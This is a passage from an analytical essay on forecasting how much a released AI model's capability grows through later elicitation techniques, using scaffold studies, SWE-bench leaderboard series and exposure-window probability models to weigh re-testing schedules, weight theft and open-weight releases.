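The company's ten past gains all cover the first year after release. A model that gained all 12 points in its first month and one that gained a point a month would both appear in the record as 12-point gains. To forecast the gain over three months or three years, the company needs to know when during the year the improvements came.

### One frozen model, tested repeatedly

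The ideal record would follow a single model whose weights never change. Evaluators would test it at release and again every month, using the best techniques available at the time, and plot the best score so far, which could only rise or stay level.

Eli and Joel explain the alternatives with a grid in which each column is a model and each row is the set of enhancements available in a given year. Moving down a column adds later enhancements to the same model, which gives the frozen-model series. Moving along a row applies the same enhancements to newer models. Moving along the diagonal combines newer models with newer enhancements, which is what people usually mean by progress in AI. Someone who steals one model's weights can only move down that model's column.

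Most published records compare successive models, either in the same scaffold or with the best scaffolds available at the time. The default list on the SWE-bench website does the first, running every model in the same simple scaffold. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) made one forecast of each kind for SWE-bench Verified. Using 17 models in a simple scaffold, they predicted that the best model of January 2026 would score 54%. When they added the best public results, they predicted 87%. The 33-point gap is an estimate of what a good scaffold would add on that date, and it doesn't show how fast a frozen model improves. The first forecast was also much too low, since Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% even with a minimal scaffold. Better new models raise the scores in a fixed scaffold without improving the models already released.

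A technique's invention date shows when it became available, but its inventors usually tested it on whatever model they had at the time. A frozen model might gain more from it than theirs did, or gain nothing.

### An early estimate of the yearly gain

Eli and Joel had no frozen-model series in 2024, so they tried to build one from invention dates. For each technique, they guessed the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) on an average task. They also guessed an exponent between 0 and 1 for how well it combined with earlier techniques of the same type, and applied that exponent to the smaller of the two gains. For example, scaffolds before LATS had a combined CEG of 7. They gave LATS a CEG of 20 and an exponent of 0.4, so the new total was 20 × 7^0.4, or about 44.

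| Type | Techniques, with date and guessed CEG | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Data | InstructGPT (March 2022, 30); coding puzzles that the model writes itself (July 2022, 5); explanations from a larger model (June 2023, 10); records of code changes (August 2023, 10) | 30, 134, 134, 169 |
| Choosing among solutions | Verifier (October 2021, 20); AlphaCode's selection methods (February 2022, 3); majority vote (March 2022, 1.5); step-by-step verifier (May 2023, 5) | 20, 22, 32, 161 |
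| Prompting | Solved examples (May 2020, 26); step-by-step reasoning (January 2022, 3) | 26, 45 |
| Scaffolding | CodeT (July 2022, 2); ReAct (October 2022, 2); Parsel (December 2022, 4); Reflexion (March 2023, 5); LATS (October 2023, 20) | 2, 3, 6, 7, 44 |
| Tools | WebGPT (December 2021, 8); RETRO (December 2021, 2); Toolformer (February 2023, 7) | 8, 9, 16 |

They then had to combine the five types. Multiplying all five totals would assume that the types never overlap, and taking only the largest would assume that the others add nothing. Their rule is a compromise. Sort the totals from largest to smallest as C₀, C₁, …, C₄, choose a constant M between 0 and 1, and calculate

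total CEG = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴).

In orders of magnitude, this is a weighted sum in which each weight is M times the one before. With their choice of M = 0.6, the totals for October 2023 combine as follows:

| Type | Total CEG | Orders of magnitude | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 169 | 2.23 | 1 | 2.23 |
| Choosing among solutions | 161 | 2.21 | 0.6 | 1.32 |
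| Prompting | 45 | 1.65 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Scaffolding | 44 | 1.64 | 0.216 | 0.35 |
| Tools | 16 | 1.20 | 0.130 | 0.16 |

With M = 0.6, the contributions add up to about 4.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of roughly 45,000. With M = 0.3, the sum is 3.1, a factor of about 1,200. If everything multiplies (M = 1), it is 8.9, a factor of more than 800 million. Eli and Joel call M arbitrary, and they picked 0.6 partly because its results seemed right in a few spot checks.

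Because of the sorting, the effect of an improvement on the combined total depends on how its type ranks. LATS raised the scaffolding total about sixfold, but scaffolding then ranked only fourth, so the combined total rose by a factor of 1.4. The same improvement in the top-ranked type would have counted in full, and nothing about scaffolds justifies that difference.

Eli and Joel repeated the calculation for each date and drew a line through the results, which had a slope of about one order of magnitude a year. Other values of M that they considered defensible gave slopes from 0.6 (M = 0.3) to 1.6 (M = 0.8). If a rate of one order of magnitude a year applied to a frozen model, after two years of new techniques it would perform like a model trained with 100 times as much compute.

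The gains came very unevenly, which the line does not show. By their rule, the total stayed at 26 from May 2020 until October 2021. It then jumped to about 2,000 by March 2022, as verifiers, browsing, step-by-step reasoning and InstructGPT all appeared within six months. Over the next nineteen months it grew another 23-fold.

Part of that later rise looks like a mistake. The data total goes from 30 to 134 when models start writing their own puzzles, although Eli and Joel gave that technique an exponent of 0, meaning it adds nothing to the earlier ones. If the total stays at 30 at that step, the final data total is 38, the combined total is about 19,000, and the rise after March 2022 shrinks to a factor of 10.

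Eli and Joel asked readers not to take the slope too seriously, for several reasons besides the general flaws of CEG. The biggest is that running costs were rising too. If the costs of the verifier (200 times a plain attempt) and LATS (about 160 times) multiply, using both would make a problem 32,000 times more expensive to run, far beyond the limit of 100 that Eli and Joel had set for a single enhancement. Some of the apparent progress therefore comes from higher spending. They had also probably missed many techniques, or could not put a number on them, which would make the slope too low. They expected these errors to roughly cancel, but this was also a guess.

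They also doubted that their method could detect diminishing returns on a single model. Researchers tend to develop techniques that suit the newest and largest models, so the list of techniques can keep growing at the same pace while an old model gains less and less. The slope is best read as a rough measure of how fast useful techniques appeared between 2020 and 2023, and for a frozen model it is more likely too high than too low.

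Their appendix has a series closer to the right one. On HumanEval, the programming benchmark, GPT-3.5 scored 48% with a plain prompt, 57% with ReAct, 68% with Reflexion and 87% with LATS. ReAct was published in October 2022, Reflexion in March 2023 and LATS in October 2023, so the best score rose by 30 points in a year. But all three scaffold scores come from the paper that introduced LATS, whose team had a strong incentive to make its own method work best, and LATS cost about 168 times as much to run as a plain attempt. Even plain scores are unreliable. Four papers tested GPT-4 on HumanEval with no enhancement and got 67%, 80%, 82% and 87%, so a frozen-model series that combined scores from different papers could show a gain of 20 points when nothing had improved.

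### Thirty-five releases of one scaffold

Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided these problems in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* by running everything themselves. They describe their work as the first controlled study to hold a model fixed and follow a scaffold through successive releases. The scaffold was Qwen Code, Alibaba's open-source programming tool, and the model was Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, which they ran on their own server so that nobody could update it. They tested 35 releases from the tool's first seven months on the same 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, with two attempts per problem, for a total of 3,500 attempts.

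The success rate averaged 30.5% and showed no significant trend. Its rank correlation with release order was 0.21, and random order would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about 23% of the time. The best score, 39%, came from one of the earliest releases, and the worst was 23%.

Meanwhile, token use rose by 70%, from about 391,000 tokens per problem in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest. The instructions and tool descriptions at the start of each task had grown by about 8%, and the newer releases took 18% more turns. Since the scaffold sends the whole conversation back to the model at every turn, the two increases compound.

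Some of the movement in the scores is noise. Two runs of the same release agreed on 87.7% of the problems, which implies a random error of about 2.5 points in each release's score. That error alone would typically spread 35 scores over about 10 points. The actual spread was 16, so some releases were probably better than others, though later ones weren't consistently better. By a rough calculation, the test could also have missed a steady rise of up to 7 points over the whole period.

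For headroom, the best release so far matters more than the latest, because a user can keep an old version. By that measure, the model reached its peak within the first few releases and gained nothing afterwards. (The peak of 39% is itself partly luck, as the highest of 35 noisy scores usually is.)

This is good evidence that months of active development don't automatically elicit more capability from a model, but much weaker evidence that the model had no more to elicit. Qwen Code is only one of many scaffolds. Its developers were also building a product, and much of their work went into things like translating the interface, which wouldn't be expected to help the model fix more bugs.

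Another limitation is the model, which uses only 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters for each token and scored only 30% on a benchmark where the best entries had already passed 75%. Ben Sghaier and colleagues say that other models may respond differently, and Hu and colleagues' results on open-ended work suggest that a stronger model might have gained from the later releases. Ben Sghaier and colleagues also stopped every attempt after ten minutes, which may have penalised releases that took more turns.

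### A year of scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Public leaderboards offer another way to build the series, since they attach dates to scores. The best candidate is Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, because so many developers built scaffolds for it. Martinez and Franch (2026), in *What’s in a Benchmark?*, counted 15 entries by September 2025 that used this model alone, more than for any other model in their main results. Anthropic released an upgraded version on 22 October 2024, and the highest scores since then form a short series:

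| Date | Best score so far | Set-up |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | 49.0% | Anthropic's own simple agent |
| 29 October 2024 | 53.0% | OpenHands, an open-source scaffold |
| End of 2024 | 62.2% | The best public scaffold known to use the model |
| February 2025 | 63.4% | AgentScope, with a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model as a helper |
| September 2025 | 63.4% | No higher entry |

The first two scores come from Ganhotra's *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024), the third from Pimpale and colleagues, and the last two from Martinez and Franch. More than 90% of the recorded gain came in the first ten weeks.

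The early steps are less certain than they look. Ganhotra found that OpenHands had copied Anthropic's prompt and file-editing tool almost unchanged, yet it solved 60 problems that Anthropic's agent didn't and failed on 40 that Anthropic's agent solved. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still happen about 6% of the time. One of the OpenHands developers told Ganhotra that running the same code on the same problems usually gives a different result each time.

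The rise to 62% is too large to be noise, but Pimpale and colleagues note that the highest-scoring scaffolds typically use more inference compute and often build in knowledge of the benchmark, for example by using separate prompts for finding the bug and writing tests. Some of the gain would therefore disappear on other programming work. Still, there was room for a better scaffold. Anthropic reported that in some attempts its agent kept going until the model filled its context window, the amount of text it can read at once.

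The starting point matters as much here as it did in HarnessOpt-Bench. Pimpale and colleagues got only about 33% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with their own simple scaffold, and the October version scored 38% in a run on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *SWE-bench Verified* page. Starting the series from either score would give a gain of 25 to 30 points instead of 14. There is also some doubt about which version each entry used, because neither Pimpale and colleagues nor Martinez and Franch separate the October version from the original June 2024 release.

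### Steady, levelling off, or in jumps

The GPT-3.5 scores climb all year, the Qwen Code scores stay flat, and the Claude scores rise fast and then level off. Three simple curves cover most of the possibilities.

A steady gain grows in proportion to time, G(t) = rt. Eli and Joel assume this in their slope, with the gain measured in orders of magnitude. The assumption makes sense if people keep finding new techniques at the same rate and those techniques keep working on the old model.

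A gain that levels off follows

G(t) = G_max (1 − e^(−t/τ)),

where G_max is the most the model can ever gain and τ sets the pace. About 63% of the gain has arrived after a time τ, and 95% after three times as long. This suits a model with a limited number of fixable faults, where people find the easy ones first.

When gains come in jumps, capability stays flat most of the time until someone invents a technique that adds a lot at once. If jumps come at random at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of no jump in the first t years is e^(−λt).

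Suppose each curve gives an average gain of 10 points in the first year. Let τ be four months for the second curve, and let the third have one jump a year on average, worth 10 points each time:

| Months after release | Steady gain | Gain that levels off | Jumps: average gain | Jumps: chance of no gain yet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 78% |
| 12 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 37% |
| 24 | 20 | 10.5 | 20 | 14% |

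The steady curve and the jumps have the same average at every date, so if the company averaged the histories of a hundred models that improved only in jumps, it would get a nearly straight line. Its new model would most likely gain nothing for three months, with a 22% chance of gaining 10 points or more, but the company might conclude from the line that the model will gain a little every month.

ByteDance Seed (2026), in *EdgeBench*, found the same contrast on a much shorter timescale. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, ran five models on 134 long tasks, such as optimising software or proving theorems, for at least twelve hours each. On individual tasks, the best score so far often stayed on a plateau for hours and then jumped. Averaged over all the tasks, it followed a smooth curve,

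S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β),

where S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time taken to reach half of it, and β sets how steep the rise is. For each model, a curve fitted to the first six and a half hours predicted the rest of the twelve to within about one point. The fit got steadily worse as the researchers averaged over fewer tasks.

*EdgeBench* tracks progress over hours of work within a single run, when no one is inventing new methods, so its curve doesn't apply to the months after a release. The warning about averages still applies, and a company worried about one dangerous task should expect less smooth progress on it than any average over tasks or models suggests.

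The Claude 3.5 Sonnet series fits the levelling curve well. With a ceiling of 14.4 points and a τ of four weeks, the curve gives gains of 3 points after one week and 13 after ten, and the actual gains were 4 and 13. But fitting two parameters to a handful of scores barely tests the curve, and the flat part has a more ordinary explanation.

### Old models look finished early

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, four months after the upgraded 3.5, and Claude 4 Sonnet in May. By September, according to Martinez and Franch, the best entry using 3.7 Sonnet alone had reached 66.4% and the best using 4 Sonnet alone had reached 76.8%. A developer who wanted a high place on the leaderboard had no reason to keep working on the old model, and its best score stopped rising at about the time that reason disappeared.

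The same thing happens to whole benchmarks. SWE-bench Lite, an earlier set of 300 problems, had 79 entries in July 2025, when Martinez and Franch collected data for their longer study, *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2026). Two months later it still had 79, while SWE-bench Verified had grown from 99 to 133. Because Lite gained no entries, a frozen model tracked there would have appeared to stop improving, as would every other model.

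Changes to the leaderboards cut the record further. From 18 November 2025, according to SourcePulse's *experiments by SWE-bench*, the Verified leaderboard accepted entries only from academic teams and research institutions with open-source methods and peer-reviewed publications. Until then, companies had supplied more than half of the entries. Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026) reports that the organisers used the current generation of models for their full new run that month. Re-testing old models would have been more useful for estimating headroom, but few people visit a leaderboard for results on last year's models.

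Suppose three models could each gain one point a month for two years, but everyone stops working on each model when its successor appears, after three, six and nine months respectively. Their recorded gains in the first year are 3, 6 and 9 points, an average of 6, although each could have gained 12. The recorded gains also differ between models, even though the possible gains were the same. A forecast based on a distribution fitted to these records would mostly reflect the developer's release schedule.

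The company's own record may have this fault. If the model that gained 2 points had a successor after three months, its entry should read "at least 2 points, last tried in month three", so that the company can treat the gain as a lower bound, like the censored CEGs in the 2023 survey. This requires knowing when people stopped trying, so the company should record the date of the last serious attempt on each model as well as the date of its best score.

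Counting attempts also helps to tell a real ceiling from neglect. If forty teams try to improve a model's best score in its second year and all fail, the model is probably close to its limit. A flat score isn't evidence of a limit if nobody tried to raise it. Even when people keep trying, the best score rises less often over time for purely statistical reasons. If every new scaffold is equally good on average and scores differ only by luck, the second has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the first, but the sixteenth has only a 1 in 16 chance of beating all fifteen before it.

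Ignoring gains that nobody pursued is reasonable when attackers can get the successor model as easily as the old one, since they also prefer the newest model. But those gains matter when the old model's weights are public and the successor is available only through a monitored service, because an attacker then has a good reason to keep working on the old model.

The company can recover the missing part of the record. Eli and Joel proposed experiments that keep the base model fixed and run it with many combinations of enhancements, and noted that the code for many enhancements is free online. Ben Sghaier and colleagues showed that the dates can be reconstructed too, because public archives keep a scaffold's old releases. The company could run each of its ten models with the best scaffold from every quarter since that model's release, under the same token budget. This would give it a frozen-model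 series for all ten without waiting.

Testing an old model with newer scaffolds would require adapting the scaffolds a little, since their designers may have assumed a model that can read more text or call tools in a newer format. Without those changes, the old model could fail for trivial reasons and appear to have reached the limit of its capability.

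## How much timing matters for a deployment decision

People may keep finding better ways to use a model for years, but a company that can withdraw the model isn't bound by its decision for that long. The *exposure window* is the time between a release decision and the next point at which the company can revise it. In the definition of unelicited capability, H(t, a, b), the window sets the date t.

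If a company withdraws its model after six months, a technique that someone invents in month ten can't make that model more dangerous. The forecast should therefore use the gains that people got from earlier models in the first six months after release. Using all the gains that people ever got from those models would make a reversible release look as risky as an irreversible one.

The window is usually longer than the interval between tests. Suppose the company starts a re-test every six months, spends a month on elicitation, and takes another month to decide on and impose a restriction. Users then have eight months of access based on the original test.

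### Hosted, published and stolen models

A *hosted* model runs on servers that the developer controls, so the developer can quickly switch it off, limit it to certain customers or add filters. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* describes how, in June 2026, a US export-control directive suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for all customers to comply. As Anthropic understood it, the trigger was a newly reported *jailbreak*, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, rather than a scheduled re-test. The jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Access returned about three weeks later, after government researchers had tested the safeguards.

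A developer can also start with a small group of users. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, so that its capabilities could be assessed, and then launched it publicly on 9 July.

Not even a regulator can recall published weights. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* notes that since August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risks and, if necessary, restrict their availability. That power can shorten the time a hosted model is in use, but it does little about weights that thousands of people have already downloaded and can keep using for as long as they want.

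Stolen weights combine features of both. The company may not know when the window opened, and switching off its service won't close it. A thief can also fine-tune the model, so the reference class has to include gains from fine-tuning. A withdrawn model can still be stolen while the company keeps a copy.

### The chance of crossing a threshold

Suppose the company's danger threshold is 1.5 orders of magnitude of training compute above the model's measured level. The median gain grows by one order of magnitude a year, which is Eli and Joel's rough slope, and the actual gain follows a bell curve around the median with a standard deviation of 0.5. The chance that outsiders have crossed the threshold after t years is

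P(t) = 1 − Φ((D − rt)/σ),

where D is the distance to the threshold (1.5), r is the yearly slope (1) and σ is the spread (0.5). After six months the median gain is 0.5, which leaves a distance of 1.0, or two standard deviations, so the chance is about 2%. The table also uses the slopes of 0.6 and 1.6 that Eli and Joel thought defensible:

| Exposure window | 0.6 orders a year | 1 order a year | 1.6 orders a year |
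|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| 6 months | 0.8% | 2.3% | 8% |
| 1 year | 4% | 16% | 58% |
| 2 years | 27% | 84% | over 99% |

With a limit of 5%, the longest acceptable window is (D − 1.645σ)/r. That is about 8 months with the middle slope, nearly 14 months with the low one and 5 months with the high one. The company that re-tests every six months but needs two more months to act has an 8-month window, so its chance is 4.8%, just under the limit.

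A shorter window also makes the forecast less sensitive to errors in the slope, because the slope is multiplied by the time. The chances given by the low and high slopes differ by 54 percentage points at one year, but by only about one point at three months. Since nobody knows the slope well, this is a strong reason to prefer short windows.

These probabilities understate the advantage of being able to withdraw a model. If outsiders cross the threshold in month five and the company withdraws the model in month six, the outsiders have the dangerous capability for a month, but they would keep it if the weights had been published. Averaged over all outcomes, including those in which nobody crosses the threshold, outsiders would have the capability for about 1.5 days of a six-month window, 15 days of a one-year window and six and a half months of a two-year window.

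Theft can cancel much of this advantage. Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone steals the weights soon after release and works on them for two years. The total chance of a crossing, by customers within six months or by the thief within two years, is then 6.4%, which is over the company's limit. Halving the chance of theft would lower the total to 4.3%. For a well-monitored hosted model, better security may therefore reduce the risk more than frequent testing would.

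A re-test doesn't automatically give the company another six months. If it shows that the model has gained the expected 0.5 orders of magnitude, only 1.0 remains before the threshold, and the chance of crossing it is 16% in the next six months and 7% in the next three. The company would then have to add safeguards or restrict the model, even though nobody had crossed the threshold yet, and the re-test protects only if the company is willing to do so.

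### If gains don't arrive steadily

The formula assumes a steady slope, but gains could level off or come in jumps. In the next table, the average gain in the first year is about one order of magnitude in every case. The levelling curve has a τ of four months and the same spread of 0.5. In the last column, jumps arrive at random, one a year on average. Each is worth exactly one order of magnitude, so it takes two to cross the threshold.

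| Exposure window | Steady gain | Gain that levels off | Jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.6% | 3% | 3% |
| 6 months | 2% | 9% | 9% |
| 1 year | 16% | 16% | 26% |
| 2 years | 84% | 18% | 59% |

If gains level off, publishing the weights is only slightly riskier over two years than over one, because most of the improvement happens in the first year. But a six-month window is then about four times as risky as the steady curve implies. The company can't pick whichever curve suits each decision, using the steady one to justify a short hosted release and the levelling one to justify publishing the weights.

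Jumps also make a fixed testing schedule less useful, because a technique that appears the day after a test will go untested until the next one. It would help to re-test both at regular intervals and whenever someone publishes a technique that clearly raises the scores of similar models.

### Re-test sooner or fit a better tail?

The company could spend its effort on shortening the window or on finding out which distribution fits. In orders of magnitude, a bell curve corresponds to a lognormal distribution of compute-equivalent gains (CEGs), and a curve with exponentially falling tails corresponds to a power law. Keeping the same median and spread, but switching to exponential tails (the Laplace distribution), gives these results:

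| Exposure window | Bell curve | Exponential tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| 3 months | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| 6 months | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| 1 year | 16% | 12% |

Moving the re-test from twelve months to six lowers the chance by 9 to 14 percentage points under either curve. Switching curves changes the chance by less than 4 points at one year and less than 1 point at six months. The heavier-tailed curve gives the lower figure at one year because it puts more probability close to the median as well as far from it. A company with a one-year window and a 5% limit should therefore bring the re-test forward before it worries about how heavy the tail is.

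The shape of the curve matters more than timing when the window is already short or the limit is very strict. Going from three months to one month removes only about half a percentage point of risk under either curve, which is less than the difference between the curves. With a limit of 0.5%, the bell curve would allow a window of two and a half months, but exponential tails would rule out a release because they give a 0.7% chance that the model is already over the threshold on the first day. Both curves allow for some chance of this, since the spread includes uncertainty about the model's current level. No re-testing schedule can lower that first-day risk, so the company would need a better initial test or better evidence about the tail.

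The shape of the tail also matters more for published weights if the threshold is far away. If the threshold were 4 orders of magnitude above the measured level instead of 1.5, the two-year chance would be about 0.003% with the bell curve and 0.2% with exponential tails. Once the weights are published, the company can't fix a mistake in those estimates by testing again later.

### Safety margins and re-testing intervals in practice

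Anthropic's experience shows that testing more often can make the tests worse. Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2026). In the October 2024 entry, it reported finishing one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline and using the extra time to improve elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests.

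In the worked example, the median gain grows by 0.25 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.8, every three months. A rushed test every three months is therefore as risky as a careful one every six months if rushing makes evaluators miss that much of the gain, and less risky if they miss less. In general, the break-even loss is the growth rate of the median gain, in orders of magnitude, multiplied by the extra time between tests.

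Evaluators could easily miss that much. Anthropic also acknowledged that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of having missed much capability was low. But in the 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues, methods of choosing among answers had CEGs of 6 or more on the benchmarks where their inventors tested them. Even if the gain on Anthropic's tests was only a third as large, tests without such a method would miss more than three months' worth of progress. Lengthening the interval was defensible if the company used the time for better elicitation.

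Anthropic's safety margin had a weaker basis. Its earlier policy called for a "6x scaling buffer", but the company reported that it hadn't designed its evaluations in one domain to establish that buffer. Because its techniques couldn't predict a buffer with confidence, it had relied on "empirical observations and rough predictions". The factor of 6 therefore didn't come from a record of how much earlier models had gained after release. Anthropic considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but wrote that it might later need quantitative predictions.

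A factor of 6 is 0.78 orders of magnitude. If that were the entire distance to the threshold in the worked example, the chance of crossing it would be 15% at three months and 29% at six. A buffer therefore needs a stated time interval, because the same factor of 6 provides much less protection when the interval doubles. These percentages are not estimates of the risk from Anthropic's releases, since the slope and spread are only illustrative and Anthropic's models may have been much further from the threshold.

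Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer contains a numerical buffer for unelicited capability. It instead recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that the risk is contained. Anthropic explained that it couldn't yet specify in advance which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold. Dropping the number is a reasonable response to poor evidence, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell how much future improvement the company has allowed for. Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.4, in effect since July, as the current text.

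Version 3.0 also committed Anthropic to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model in between, it has to explain how that model changes the analysis. Each report is an opportunity to reconsider a release. But the commitment doesn't explicitly require Anthropic to retest older models with the newest scaffolds, and a report that relied on old scores would not shorten the exposure window.

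Version 3.0 recommends stronger security against weight theft for more dangerous models. For models that could help people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, it recommends precautions against opportunistic theft. For models that could help expert teams cause something far worse than past catastrophes, it recommends protection roughly at SL4, a demanding level on a security scale developed by the think tank RAND. These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote that it couldn't commit to following them on its own.

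OpenAI and Google DeepMind have broadly similar voluntary frameworks. *AI Safety Frameworks* (The AI Downside, 2026) points out that each company writes its own thresholds, runs its own evaluations and can revise the rules. A company could therefore meet a demanding schedule by lengthening it, as Anthropic did, so the reasons for a change matter as much as the interval.

### Overtaking by newer models

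An old model's headroom may add less to the danger than the probabilities suggest. By the time outsiders have worked out how to get a dangerous capability from it, they may be able to get the same capability from a newer model with almost no effort.

Kinniment and colleagues found that the length of software tasks that AI models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. ErnestScribbler found that METR's estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, so the pace is better established than any one model's time horizon. To keep up with new models, an old model would need a tenfold gain from elicitation alone within a year. When METR compared its own scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, it found no significant gain.

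But a hosted model that its developer monitors isn't a full substitute for published weights for an attacker, so the fair comparison is with other models whose weights are public.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models take to catch up with proprietary ones. For each major open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first had a score at least as high on an index of general ability to when the open model's weights became public. The lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3, 175 for Amazon Ergo and only 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026.

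Other measures give similar or slightly longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of about 4.4 months from METR's data on task length. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag of six to seven months on hacking. A company worried about hacking should use that figure rather than the one for general ability.

In the worked example, suppose the company publishes its model's weights today, and six months later another company's hosted model reaches the danger threshold without any special elicitation. If an open-weight model follows 64 days after that, attackers can get the capability elsewhere after about 8 months, and the chance that they had already got it from the company's model is 5%. If the lag is seven months, they can get it elsewhere after 13 months, and the chance is 20%. Both are far below the 84% chance that someone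 crosses the threshold within two years, so overtaking greatly reduces the extra risk from publishing weights, though not necessarily to below the company's limit.

Those lags are also close to the best case, because Raschka measured them on the day of a release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, because no stronger open-weight model had been released. Someone waiting for open-weight models to reach a particular threshold may have to wait for another release or two.

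The company also cannot be sure that newer models will keep becoming public at the same pace. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The June directive had already shown that a government can remove hosted models from the market. If developers or governments hold back the newest models because they are dangerous, an older model with published weights could remain the best one available to attackers for much longer. The overtaking argument would then fail when people were most worried about dangerous capabilities.

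The argument can also become circular. Suppose four developers each plan to publish a model with a 20% chance of crossing the threshold, and each thinks its own release adds little because the other three will publish anyway. If the chances are independent, there is a 59% chance that at least one model crosses. They probably aren't independent, since the same technique may work on several models. Each developer is right about its own contribution only if it treats the other releases as fixed.

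Developers have written versions of the argument into their rules. The AI Downside reports that one of the three large companies has a clause allowing it to lower its bar if a rival releases first. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's rules allows a *marginal risk analysis*, an argument that its models add relatively little to the risk that other companies' models already create. The stated concern is that if careful developers paused alone, the ones with the weakest protections would set the pace. But the company must also acknowledge significant absolute risks. If the marginal argument plays a major role in a decision, the Risk Report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company. This is a sensible safeguard because a company in a race has an incentive to overestimate how quickly its rivals will catch up.

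### What published weights add, and how defences change

A model with published weights can add some risk even after newer models overtake it. It may be small enough to run on cheap hardware, already adapted to an attacker's tools, or free of restrictions that were built into its successors. Publishing weights also limits what governments can achieve later. If they agreed in 2028 to keep models above a certain capability off the market, they could withdraw hosted models but not weights published in 2026. People would also keep improving the set-ups for those weights.

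Davidson and colleagues cite proposals that developers offer highly dangerous models only through access they can revoke, or not at all. This is a good reason to be more cautious about publishing a model's weights than about hosting it, but an old model may never become dangerous if gains level off or if it started far below the threshold.

Defences can improve during the same period, which raises the threshold. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) says that defenders used its Claude models to find more than 33,000 critical and high-severity flaws in widely used software before attackers could exploit them. A model that could have broken into many systems in January may find fewer openings in December, even if its skills have improved.

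In the worked example, if better defences raise the threshold by 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, the chance of crossing it falls from 16% to about 5% at one year and from 84% to 42% at two years. The 0.3 is invented, and nobody has measured this effect in units of training compute. After a flaw is found, users stay exposed until someone fixes it and they install the fix, which some never do. Better defences against one kind of attack may not help against another, so the company would need separate evidence for hacking and for biological weapons.

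Defenders benefit most if they get access before attackers do, which favours hosting a model first and deciding about its weights later. The company could host its model for six months, re-test it with the techniques invented in that time, and compare it with the open-weight models then available. If the model has gained only 0.1 orders of magnitude and an equally capable open-weight model already exists, publishing its weights would probably add little risk. If it has gained 0.8, it is just 0.7 orders below the threshold, and the company can still keep the weights private.
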